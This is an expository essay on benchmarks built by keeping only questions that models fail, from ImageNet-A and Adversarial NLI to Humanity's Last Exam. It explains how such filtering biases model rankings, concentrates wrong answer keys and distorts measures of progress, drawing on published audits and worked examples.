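Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) filtered images in the same way in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They built ImageNet-A from photographs that two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, got wrong. They collected pictures of 200 kinds of object and threw out any that the networks recognised in at least one of ten crops, or for which either network gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. This cut 81,413 pictures of dragonflies to 8,925. A second program limited how often the same wrong label could appear, which left 1,452, and graduate students chose 80 clear ones by hand. This filtering is much harsher than AFLite's, which removes the easiest examples and keeps those of middling difficulty. The full set has 7,500 images, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of them right.

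Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal photographs of these 200 classes, but a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A. Other models, which had played no part in the selection, also did badly. ResNet-152, a larger model of the same family, scored 6.1%, Res2Net-152 scored 22.4%, and DeiT-base, which has a completely different design, scored 28.2%. Later models classify most of the images correctly. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores between 69.3% and 87.3% for five later image models.

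Hendrycks and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that image classifiers share weaknesses, and the results support that. The differences between the models are harder to interpret. Replacing the building blocks of ResNet-50 with the newer Res2Net design raised accuracy from 2.2% to 14.6%. They see gains like this as a sign that better designs make models more robust, but some of the gain may instead come from Res2Net being less similar to the networks used to choose the pictures. Even VGG-16, an older and normally weaker network, scored slightly higher than the new ResNet-50, at 2.6%. Separating the two explanations would require filtering the same pictures again with a different network and checking whether the models' ranking changed.

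### Eighteen adversary models on four datasets

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary in the AFLite filter, then tested all 18 on each resulting set. They did this for MNLI, SNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They trained each model from three random starting points, ran the filter three times, and averaged the results.

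Phang and colleagues also changed AFLite so that it filtered only the test questions. The original version filters both the training and test data, so a lower score could come from either. They trained the weak classifiers on training examples alone, then removed every test question whose predictability score reached 0.75. They trained the models under test on unfiltered data. In most cases, the first pass removed more than half the test questions.

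Stronger adversary models produced harder tests for almost every model. On the full MNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. When the adversary was the large version of DeBERTa v3, the strongest of the 18, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores fell less on the commonsense questions, where most models stayed well above chance. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that this happens because weak models rely on simple rules of thumb, and a strong adversary removes the questions that break those rules by answering them correctly, while a weak adversary leaves them in.

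The models' ranking depended on which model had filtered the questions, especially on MNLI and SNLI. On the commonsense sets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order kept changing. When a model was tested on questions filtered by its own base model (the general model that researchers train further for a particular task, which different models can share), it almost always ranked several places lower than on the full set, and never higher. The exceptions were the very weakest models, which had no room to fall. The ranking was unstable even without these cases. Filtering with stronger models also left a larger share of questions on which human annotators disagreed.

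Phang and colleagues then trained the models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. About half were at chance on the first round, and only the largest DeBERTa models were clearly above chance on the second and third. RoBERTa-large, the adversary in those two rounds, was well below chance on both. Their conclusion is tentative because only two of their 18 models had served as adversaries in this kind of data collection.

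### Can such a test rank models?

Bowman, a co-author of that study, argues that failure-selected tests cannot rank models fairly. People use benchmarks largely to decide which system is better, so the ranking should reflect ability at the task. But a model scores zero on a test built from its own failures, whatever its ability, and similar models get low scores. Bowman calls the result a ranking artifact, a pattern in the rankings that one can predict without knowing anything about the models' ability. For example, anyone who knew which model was the adversary in each round of Adversarial NLI could have guessed the direction of the reversal between BERT and RoBERTa in advance.

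Bowman and George Dahl had made a separate objection in 2021, that a harder test isn't necessarily a more valid one. They want a language test to cover the normal variety of language, include questions on every skill the task needs, and leave no shortcuts that let a bad model score well. Selecting by failure ensures that the best current models score badly, so the test seems to have something left to measure, but it doesn't make the questions more representative of the task. It also makes the test's content depend on the adversary model's weaknesses. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, for example, 38% of a sample of 500 examples depended on numbers, mostly dates and ages. That share reflects what the workers found would fool BERT, rather than a decision about how much of the test should involve numbers.

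AFLite does address one item on their list, since it removes shortcuts. The second objection is therefore weaker against AFLite than against adversarial data collection, though AFLite also removes questions that test real skills.

Defenders of these tests can answer the first objection by saying that the questions are hard for all models. If the questions exploited only one model's quirks, other models would do well on them, and on ImageNet-A and Adversarial NLI they clearly didn't. Le Bras and colleagues found the same on SNLI with three different adversary models, one of which, ESIM, is older and weaker than the other two. Unlike in Phang's experiment, the models they tested were also trained on the filtered data.

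| Model tested | No filter | ESIM as adversary | BERT as adversary | RoBERTa as adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (with ELMo) | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |

All three models lose accuracy at every step to the right, and their order never changes. But for the ranking to be fair, the size of each model's loss must also be unrelated to which model did the filtering. RoBERTa's lead over BERT was 1.3 points without a filter, 9.6 with BERT as the filter, and 5.6 with RoBERTa as the filter. Between the BERT filter and the RoBERTa filter, RoBERTa lost 8.8 points, BERT 4.8 and ESIM 2.3. RoBERTa stayed first only because its lead under the BERT filter was larger than its extra loss.

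Phang and colleagues suggest a more benign explanation for much of the reshuffling. A strong filter leaves mostly questions that no model can answer reliably, so all the scores end up close to chance and to one another. On MNLI, the strongest filters left all 18 models within about ten points, so neighbouring scores were an average of 0.6 points apart. If two equally good models had a true accuracy of 40% and made independent errors, their scores on a filtered set of 1,000 questions would still differ by more than two points about a third of the time. The top seven models on MNLI were also close before filtering, scoring between 89.1% and 90.8%. On Cosmos QA, the same seven were spread over 13 points, and the order changed less with filtering.

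This probably accounts for much of the instability, but it can't account for all of it. Luck would move a model from the middle of the table up about as often as down, whereas filtering with a model's own base model never moved it up. Convergence towards chance also doesn't explain why RoBERTa scored 22% on a test where guessing would score 33%. Even where the explanation is right, the test is still no use for ranking models, because their scores are so close together that luck decides the order.

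### Filtering with several adversary models

Both Nie and colleagues and Phang and colleagues suggest using a more varied group of adversary models, so that filtering doesn't penalize just one model. This works only if the models differ from one another. The RoBERTa models used as adversaries in Adversarial NLI differed only in their random starting points, and RoBERTa still scored below BERT. Kazemi and colleagues used a general model and a reasoning model as the two references for BIG-Bench Extra Hard, but both were Gemini models, so a weakness common to that family could still have shaped the tasks.

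The effect also depends on the rule for keeping a question. Suppose models A, B and C each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, so each has 90% accuracy. A and B are the adversaries, and they have 40 failures in common. Keeping every question that at least one of them fails leaves 160 questions, while keeping only those that both fail leaves 40. C, which plays no part in the selection, fails 60 of the 160 and 30 of the 40.

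| Rule | Questions kept | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if either adversary fails | 160 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Keep only if both adversaries fail | 40 | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The first rule gives both adversaries a fairly mild penalty. Under the second, which is close to the rule used for Humanity's Last Exam, both adversaries score zero, and a third adversary would too. Under either rule, the outsider appears to be the best of the three models, even though all three are equally good.

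Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, provide the best measurements of this penalty on recent models. They used a language model to draft 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan, gave them to a pool of seven open-weight models, and kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong. To see how this selection affects a model outside the pool, they repeated it with only six of the models and tested the seventh on the resulting questions. The penalty for being in the pool is a model's score as an outsider minus its score as a pool member. They report this figure for six of the seven models.

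| Model | All 2,665 questions | As an outsider | As a pool member | Penalty (points) | Questions only this model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 0.8 | 17 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 2.3 | 63 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 1.8 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 3.2 | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 2.4 | 74 |
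| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% | 6.0 | 191 |

The last column accounts for the whole penalty. When a model joins the pool, the only questions it adds to the test are those that it got wrong and all the others got right. If the other six models select n questions and the full pool selects N, then

score as a pool member = score as an outsider × n/N

For Llama this is 52.9% × 1,505/1,696, or 46.9%. A model whose mistakes overlap heavily with those of the other models is therefore penalized very little. Llama was penalized the most because it made the most mistakes that no other model made.

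Huang and colleagues report that the selection preserves the ranking of the models. This is guaranteed for models in the pool, because the test keeps every question that any of them failed, so each model makes the same number of errors on the 1,696 selected questions as on the original 2,665.

Comparisons between pool members and outsiders have no such guarantee. Huang and colleagues checked them with Qwen3.8-27B, which had taken no part in the selection. It scored 72.0% on all 2,665 questions, 1.9 points behind gemma-4-31B, a pool member. On the selected questions the two tied at 59.0%. The tie erases gemma's lead, though Huang and colleagues count it as a success for the method. The filter had removed about 50 questions that Qwen got wrong, because the whole pool had answered them correctly, but it had kept every question that gemma got wrong. When gemma is scored as an outsider too, it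 gets 61.3% and leads again.

Evaluators who filter with several models can correct for this bias by reporting each adversary's score on the questions that the other adversaries selected, and comparing models not used for filtering with that score. This requires a record of which model failed which question. Without that record, it is safer to leave the adversary models out of the ranking or to rank all models on the unfiltered questions. Phang and colleagues similarly advise against using the adversary models to measure how difficult a filtered test is.

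The effect is much harder to detect by comparing different models with each other. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of whether models respond safely to harmful medical requests in Japanese, kept only requests that at least two of five model families had refused. Since this selects for good behaviour, it may give those families an unfair advantage. To check, the paper compares their safety scores with those of three models from outside the five families. On a ten-point scale, the three outside models averaged 6.17, while Claude and GPT models averaged 8.81 and 8.75, Qwen models 6.27, and Gemini and DeepSeek models 5.66 and 5.62. The paper concludes that the differences are consistent with real differences in safety. That may well be right, and the results rule out a large advantage common to all five families. But with only three models for comparison, and a spread of three points among the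 five families, a half-point advantage would be undetectable. Huang and colleagues could detect penalties of one or two points because they compared each model with itself.

The penalty in OpenTWBench is mild, but so is the filter. Models in the pool still scored between 47% and 75%, and within seven weeks the best newer model had reached 91.6%. Evaluators who want a test to stay difficult for longer will be tempted to keep only the questions that every adversary fails, and under that rule adding adversaries doesn't spread the penalty at all. Filtering with more adversaries also takes more computation and, as Phang and colleagues point out, would still favour questions with disputed answers.

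Bowman would prefer to build tests without an adversary model. Evaluators would decide which skills and kinds of text matter, hire careful people to write a representative sample of questions, and check the answers thoroughly. Adversarial collection could still help them find out which kinds of question are worth including. If they want an adversary, they can use a person without the relevant qualifications, so that no model in the ranking influences which questions are chosen. This approach is slower and produces smaller tests, which Bowman considers acceptable, partly because researchers no longer need a large training set for every benchmark.

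## How filtering concentrates wrong and disputed answers

A model fails a question when its answer differs from the answer key, the reference answer that evaluators grade against. Usually the model is wrong, but sometimes the key is wrong and the model is right. Selecting the questions that a good model fails therefore discards most of the sound questions, because the model answers them correctly, and keeps nearly all the questions with wrong keys.

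### The share of wrong keys after filtering

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys. The adversary model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly and never matches the key on the 50 faulty ones, so it is marked wrong on 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. If evaluators keep only these 145 questions, the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%. Even a perfect solver would score only 66% on this test.

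In general, let e be the share of wrong keys before filtering, a the adversary model's accuracy on sound questions, and m the share of faulty questions on which its answer matches the wrong key. After filtering, the share of wrong keys is

e(1 − m) ÷ [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

Filtering multiplies the ratio of faulty to sound questions by (1 − m)/(1 − a). In the example, this factor is 10, so the ratio rises from 50:950 to 50:95.

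A stronger adversary model makes the share worse, because it fails fewer of the sound questions and still fails the faulty ones. With the same 1,000 questions and m = 0:

| Adversary's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |
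| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

Requiring several adversary models to fail has the same effect as using one stronger model. If three models are each 90% accurate on the sound questions but all miss the same 3% of them, keeping only the questions that all three miss leaves about 29 sound questions and 50 faulty ones.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that m is zero. Some wrong keys are common mistakes that models also make, and the filter removes those questions as too easy. If the adversary model matched half of the wrong keys in the first example, the share of wrong keys would rise to 21% instead of 34%. Filtering would leave the share unchanged only if the model matched wrong keys as often as right ones, which is unlikely for a good model.

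### When people disagree about the answer

The stronger the adversary model, the less people agree on the answers to the questions that its filter keeps. Five online workers separately judged each test question in SNLI and MNLI, the two sets of sentence pairs that Phang and colleagues filtered. At least three workers had to agree on a label, which became the answer key. Agreement was high on the questions that the filter removed in its first pass, whichever model served as the adversary. Smaller test sets don't explain the lower agreement on the remaining questions, because the number of these questions did not fall steadily as the adversary got stronger.

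Low agreement doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether these questions are hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and they cite earlier research in which careful people read the same sentence pair differently. On that view, the questions are worth keeping because disagreement is a fact about language that a good model should capture.

When a test allows only one right answer, an ambiguous question can get an answer key that is much like a wrong one. Suppose that on each of many questions, 60% of readers would say the premise entails the hypothesis and 40% would say it neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. A majority vote among five readers picks the less common reading 32% of the time. A model that always gives the more common reading fails on exactly those questions, so a filter that keeps the model's failures selects them. If five new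 people voted on the selected questions, most of the keys would change. This is the same regression to the mean that affects targets chosen for a noisy failure.

Phang and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more judgements on the disputed questions and asking models to predict how people's answers divide. That would answer the objection, but it requires different scoring from the accuracy used in most failure-selected tests.

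### Items that a program altered

The problem is worse when a program writes the test items. Many attacks on language models change a few words of a sentence until the model's answer changes, but still treat the original answer as correct. If the edit turns a favourable film review into an unfavourable one, a model that correctly labels the changed review is counted as fooled.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues) applied a range of such attacks to GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and had people check the results. Five workers labeled each item that passed automatic checks, and the item stayed only if at least four of them chose the original label. About 90% of the generated items did not make it into the benchmark. One attack, TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, changed the model's answer on 61.5% of the MNLI examples that the model had got right. Its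 success rate was 1.55% when counting only the altered sentences that passed every check.

The paper's summary attributes the whole 90% to items that changed the meaning or misled the human readers, which is an overstatement. According to the paper's breakdown, automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the items. Some of those had too many altered words, but others were rejected because they caused errors in only one of the three models that Wang and colleagues used to generate attacks, which is unrelated to whether the answer key was right. Among the items that people read, 30% to 40% failed for lack of agreement and another 20% to 30% because the right answer had changed. So 50% to 70% of the items that people read were disputed or had the wrong key. Anyone who skipped the human review would have recorded most of those as model failures.

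### How the organisers built Humanity's Last Exam

Experts wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, so its answer keys should be far better than that, but its filter was strict. Phan and colleagues tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass with one model right, to allow for a lucky guess.

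According to the published account of the exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made anyone with an accepted question a co-author. They also encouraged contributors to adjust a question, for example by adding answer choices, when a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

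A contributor with a correct answer key had to find a question that up to six leading models couldn't solve. A mistaken key made it much easier to pass the filter, because any model that solved the question would be marked wrong. So even without any cheating, questions with mistaken keys passed at a higher rate than questions with correct ones.

The 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions for review, so filtering could have made wrong keys at most a little over five times as common as they were among the attempts. That would happen if every question with a wrong key passed. An error rate of 3% among the attempts would then become about 16% among the questions sent to reviewers. This limit is rough because one question could account for several attempts.

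Reviewers with graduate degrees then examined the 13,000 questions. Each question got one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor improve it. About 6,000 went forward as candidates for a second round, in which organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. The organisers published 2,500 questions and hold back a private set. Because many questions were so specialised, the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes. This kind of review catches vague wording and questions that break the rules, but it is much less likely to catch a plausible derivation with a mistake in the middle, which the filter tends to let through.

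### What the audits counted

Several groups have since checked the answers. The best-known figure comes from FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching the scientific literature. It found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that were wrong or misleading given published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse used both human review and AI analysis.

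The organisers reported lower rates. For their general audit, university students worked through a sample of 200 questions in full, and Phan and colleagues used the results to estimate that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public exam. After the FutureHouse result, they also arranged a review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which gave a dispute rate of about 18%.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, while several AI models made eight attempts at solving it. In-house experts then approved 668 questions unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the questions that looked fixable, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 were left as "uncertain".

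Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) made the most recent check while preparing physics problems for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of whether language models can find errors in written reasoning. They closely reviewed 99 questions and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

| Audit | Questions covered | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
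| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | Wrong or misleading answer, judged by published research | 29% |
| Organisers, general | Sample of 200 from the whole exam | Expert disagreement with the answer | 15.4% |
| Organisers, life sciences | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert disagreement with the answer | 18% |
| HLE-Verified | All 2,500 | A repair to the question, answer or explanation | 46% |
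| HLE-Verified | All 2,500 | Validity that the checkers couldn't settle | 28% |
| Physics check | 99 text-only problems | Incorrect or unphysical answer | 16% |

These figures measure different things, so it would be a mistake to average them or to treat the highest and lowest as the ends of a margin of error. FutureHouse and the organisers covered similar subjects but applied different standards. The exam accepts questions based on unpublished research, so an answer can conflict with the literature and still be right. A check against the literature would miss a wrong answer on a topic nobody has published on. The estimate also depends on how reviewers' opinions are combined. Phan and colleagues say that their 18% would become 25% if a single dissenting reviewer were enough to count against a question, which would close more than half of the gap with FutureHouse.

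Many of the 1,143 repairs in HLE-Verified changed only the explanation, which plays no part in grading, so its figures do not mean that only 27% of the exam is sound. The published scores give an estimate of how many repairs did affect grading. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer changed and 9.95 points on the full set, so those questions must make up about 26% of the set. Scores from four other models imply the same share, and scores from the remaining two imply 24% and 29%. The 26% includes repairs to the wording, so it is not the rate of wrong answer keys. In computer science, nearly all the faults in the wording were errors of notation or formatting.

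Questions in the "uncertain" group aren't necessarily wrong, either. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle the answer. Engineering, the humanities and a mixed "other" category make up about 22% of the exam, or 550 questions, and any of these that didn't pass at the first stage went into the uncertain group.

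The physics check covers a narrow class of questions. Yeadon and colleagues started with 228 questions in physics and related fields, and dropped those that had images, were multiple-choice, or needed only a recalled fact. The result covers nearly everything in that class but is weak evidence about the rest of the exam. It also depends on what counts as a fault. They dropped 11 more questions during the work because the problem was ill-posed or had several defensible answers. One, on metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The key assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong. Of the 79 remaining questions, 14 had corrected answers, so at most two of the 16 wrong answers can have been among the 11 dropped questions. Adding the other dropped questions, of which there are at least nine, brings the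 total to at least 25 of 99. The fault rate from the same review is therefore 16% if only wrong answers count, and at least 25% if disputed ones count too.

### Do corrections made with models favour models?

Models typically score 7 to 10 percentage points higher on HLE-Verified than on the original exam, and most keep the same rank. Gemini 3 Pro is first on both versions and Grok 4.1 is last, although the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.2 narrows from seven points to five. Models also look less overconfident after the corrections. On the questions with revised wording or answers, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. A model that gives a right answer with high confidence looks overconfident when the key is wrong, so some of the overconfidence that the exam's organisers report must come from errors in the exam.

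A gain was to be expected because the filter kept only questions on which the adversary model was marked wrong. In the example of 1,000 questions, that model scores zero on the 145 selected ones. If the evaluators correct the 50 wrong keys, and the model answered 90% of those questions correctly, its score rises to 31%. If they delete the 50 questions instead, which also removes every wrong key, its score stays at zero.

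Some of the gain may not be real. Models helped check the questions in HLE-Verified, and a systematic failure by several strong models could prompt another review of a question. During repairs, models also proposed answers after seeing earlier answers from other models. Suppose the evaluators in the example correct all 50 wrong keys but also change 10 of the 95 sound ones to the model's mistaken answer. The score then becomes 38% instead of 31%, and the test has 10 new errors, all of which favour the model. Reviewers are less likely to find a wrong key that matches the models' answers, because the match gives them no reason to check it.

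Zhai and colleagues had safeguards against this. Experts made the final decisions, the two repair teams worked independently, and agreement among models did not count as proof. Zhai and several colleagues work at Alibaba, some in the group that develops the Qwen models, but there is no sign that the work favoured Qwen. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, a little less than the average of nine. That comparison can't reveal an advantage that all models share.

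Yeadon and colleagues give a reason for caution about using models as checkers. They gave seven models a worked solution and an answer labelled as known to be correct, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. When they replaced the true answer with a flawed solution's own wrong conclusion, the share of flawed solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When they paired a sound solution with a false answer, the share of sound solutions flagged rose by 58 points, with the models usually claiming that a particular intermediate step was wrong. The models were checking for agreement with the supplied answer much more than they were checking the reasoning. A model shown a proposed correction may well do the same, whether or not the correction is right.

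The published figures also make it possible to calculate how each model did on the questions whose wording and answers did not change.

| Model | Revised questions, original version | Revised questions, corrected version | All other questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 48% | 36% |
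| Grok 4.1 | 8% | 43% | 24% |

After correction, the revised questions are easier for every model than the rest of the exam, and much easier for the weaker models. Many of them may have passed the filter because of a wrong key and never been very hard, but the same pattern would appear if the corrections were biased towards the models' answers. "All other questions" also includes the uncertain ones, and wrong keys among those lower the figures in the last column.

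The size of the overall gain suggests that most of it is real. If about 15% of the keys are wrong, as the organisers' audit implies, and a model knows the right answer to half of those questions, correcting them would add nearly eight points. People solved the questions in that audit, so its estimate doesn't depend on models agreeing with one another. To measure how much of the gain is spurious, experts could solve a random sample of the revised questions without seeing the old key, the new key or any model's answer, and the evaluators could count how often their answers matched each key.

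### Filter, subject or review

None of these audits shows that the filter caused the errors. Graduate-level questions are hard to write correctly, and some cover topics that specialists disagree about. An exam with the same contributors and the same five-minute limit but no filter would still have wrong answers.

The filter multiplies the contributors' initial error rate. At the upper limit of about five, an initial rate of only about 3% would produce a 15% error rate among the questions that went to review, and about 5% would produce 26%. Those initial rates are modest for people writing difficult questions in their own field. The filter could therefore account for most of the wrong keys in the exam, and brief review could explain why they survived. But the initial rate could equally have been 10%, with fewer of the faulty questions passing the filter and reviewers removing many of those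 that did. The audits are consistent with either explanation because they looked only at questions that had already passed.

Differences between subjects don't separate the causes either. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not pass at the first stage, 38% of the answers in biology and medicine were definitely wrong, while in physics, engineering and the humanities the checkers mostly could not decide. Every question faced the same kind of filter, but the filter concentrates errors more in subjects where the adversary models are stronger, so two subjects with equally careful contributors could still end up with different error rates.

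The missing evidence is an audit of the questions that were rejected because the models answered them correctly. Checkers could take random samples of the rejected questions and the ones that passed, and solve them without knowing which sample each came from. A large difference between the two error rates would suggest that the filter was responsible, while similar rates would suggest that the errors came from the subjects and the contributors. If the organisers still have the logged attempts, this would take no more work than the audits they have already run.

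## What scores on failure-selected tests say about progress

Even with a perfect answer key, a model scores near zero on a test made from its own failures, because the evaluators removed the questions it could answer. Later models raise the score, often quickly, but progress on the wider task may be slower. How much slower depends on how much of the task the filter removed.

### How a small gain becomes a steep rise

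Suppose the adversary model's accuracy on the wider task is a. A newer model correctly answers a share r of the questions that the adversary got right, and scores s on the questions that it got wrong, which make up the test. The newer model's accuracy on the wider task is

b = a · r + (1 − a) · s

If the newer model loses nothing that the adversary could do (r = 1), each point gained on the wider task becomes 1/(1 − a) points on the test. The same rise from 0% to 50% can then mean very different things:

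| Adversary's accuracy on the wider task | Newer model's accuracy on the wider task | Gain on the wider task | Gain on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25 points | 50 points |
| 80% | 90% | 10 points | 50 points |
| 95% | 97.5% | 2.5 points | 50 points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 50 points |

Scores on a failure-selected test rise more steeply afterward when the adversary model is better. A newer model can even outscore the adversary on the test without being more accurate overall. If both models have 80% overall accuracy and the newer one gets 95% of the adversary's correct answers right, it must also get 20% of the adversary's errors right, and those errors make up the test. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that this rewards researchers for building models that are different without being better. For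 example, a researcher could avoid all the training data used for the adversary model so that the two models' mistakes overlap less.

### The rise on Humanity's Last Exam

The table below gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues published the first scores with the exam, and the two later ones come from the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their developers.

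| Model | Score | Helped screen the questions | Questions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes | All |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | No | All |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes | All |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Yes | All |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | No | All |
| o1 | 8.0% | Yes | All |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | No | Text only |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 13.4% | No | Text only |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.9% | No | Text only |
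| Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | No | Text only |

Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Models sometimes guess a question right on a second try, and the researchers could have removed those questions too but chose to keep them. Guessing alone can produce scores of this size. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so a system that guessed on those and left the rest blank would average at most about 4.8%. Four of the first eight models scored less than that.

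The four screening models in the table had all failed these questions before, except for some multiple-choice questions that one of them could get right. Their scores of 2.7% to 8.0% therefore roughly indicate how much of a score comes from luck and regression to the mean. A score of 55.5% is far above that range. Some of the increase may come from newer models having trained on the published questions, which is one reason the organisers keep a private set. The rest is a real gain on these questions, and a large one if a sizeable share of the answer keys are wrong.

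A gain on the final questions corresponds to a much smaller gain on the wider set of questions that contributors tried. The screening models failed on only about 19% of the logged attempts. If the final questions are typical of that 19%, answering 55.5% of them correctly adds roughly ten percentage points to a model's score across all the attempts. The gain would presumably be smaller still on ordinary academic questions, because the contributors were already trying to write difficult ones.

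When Phan and colleagues released the exam, they expected scores to rise quickly. They thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, because scores on other benchmarks had gone from near zero to near perfect in a short time. They also said that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do research.

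Scores with and without tools should be reported separately. Phan and colleagues describe no web search in the screening, though they later used models with search to identify and remove questions that were easy to look up. A model that can search the web or run code has an advantage the screening models lacked, so comparing its score with GPT-4o's 2.7% would mix the effect of the tools with the effect of a better model. Artificial Analysis grades a single answer per question and mentions no tools for this exam, although it does for some of its other tests, so its scores are probably without tools. They cover 2,158 text-only questions, which makes o3-mini's 13.4% the fairest starting point in the table. Newer models have come out since the leaderboard recorded these results.

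### Driving a human to zero

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argues that absolute scores on failure-selected tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". The adversary model, whose failures determine which questions are kept, scores zero whether it fails on half of all questions or one in a million, so its score doesn't show how capable it is.

A person can also score 0% on a test made only of examples they failed, because careful readers sometimes disagree with the majority opinion that serves as the answer key. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several natural language inference datasets. Suppose a careful reader agrees with the majority on 9,000 of 10,000 examples. On a test made of the other 1,000, that reader scores 0%. This score doesn't show that the reader can't understand English, so a model's 0% on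 a test built the same way can't show that the model doesn't understand it.

Evaluators built the existing failure-selected tests from models' mistakes, so comparing people's high scores on them with models' low scores is biased against the models. If a person and a model each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and they share 20 mistakes, each scores 80% on the questions the other got wrong. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) say in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that evaluators often choose benchmark tasks on which current models do poorly compared with humans, which biases the comparison. They give HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples.

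High scores on failure-selected tests are still meaningful. A model that gets 90% on a test with a sound answer key can clearly do most of what is on the test, no matter who chose the questions. But the score doesn't show how the model does on the questions that the filter removed, which, as Bowman and Dahl note, can include all the questions on a skill the adversary model had already mastered.

Low scores on these tests have misled people. Bowman found papers that cited results on Adversarial NLI without mentioning that people had written its examples to fool particular models. One claimed from these results that language models ignore negation, and another that numerical reasoning had been shown to be difficult for them. A third paper cited results on data filtered with AFLite as evidence that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems based on language models. AFLite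 uses weak classifiers, so it doesn't force any model's score to exactly zero, but Bowman points out that it can still distort absolute scores by any amount.

Old failures cause a similar problem when people cite them as if they applied to current models. In 2017, Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The additions fooled many of the best models of the time but not people. The best model they studied scored 81 on the original questions and 39 on one altered set. XLNet, from 2019, scored 89 and 69, a drop about half as large. Papers published after 2019 still cited the 2017 results as a weakness of current systems. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, from 2018.

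Bowman calls such understatement dangerous, even when it is meant to discourage companies from using a harmful system, such as a biased one for screening job applicants. A company that can see the system working well for its own purposes will stop trusting researchers who say that it understands nothing, and may then ignore accurate warnings about bias. Understatement also makes it harder to prepare for the effects of systems that work very well, because preparation has to start early.

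Counting how often people fool a model avoids some of these problems. Bowman and Dahl suggest occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid examples that each of several systems gets wrong. Unlike the model's score on the resulting test, the rate at which people fool it isn't zero by construction. In Adversarial NLI, this rate fell by more than half when stronger models replaced the first one, although the rounds aren't strictly comparable because writers had more attempts per passage in the later ones.

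### BIG-Bench Hard and a new way of prompting

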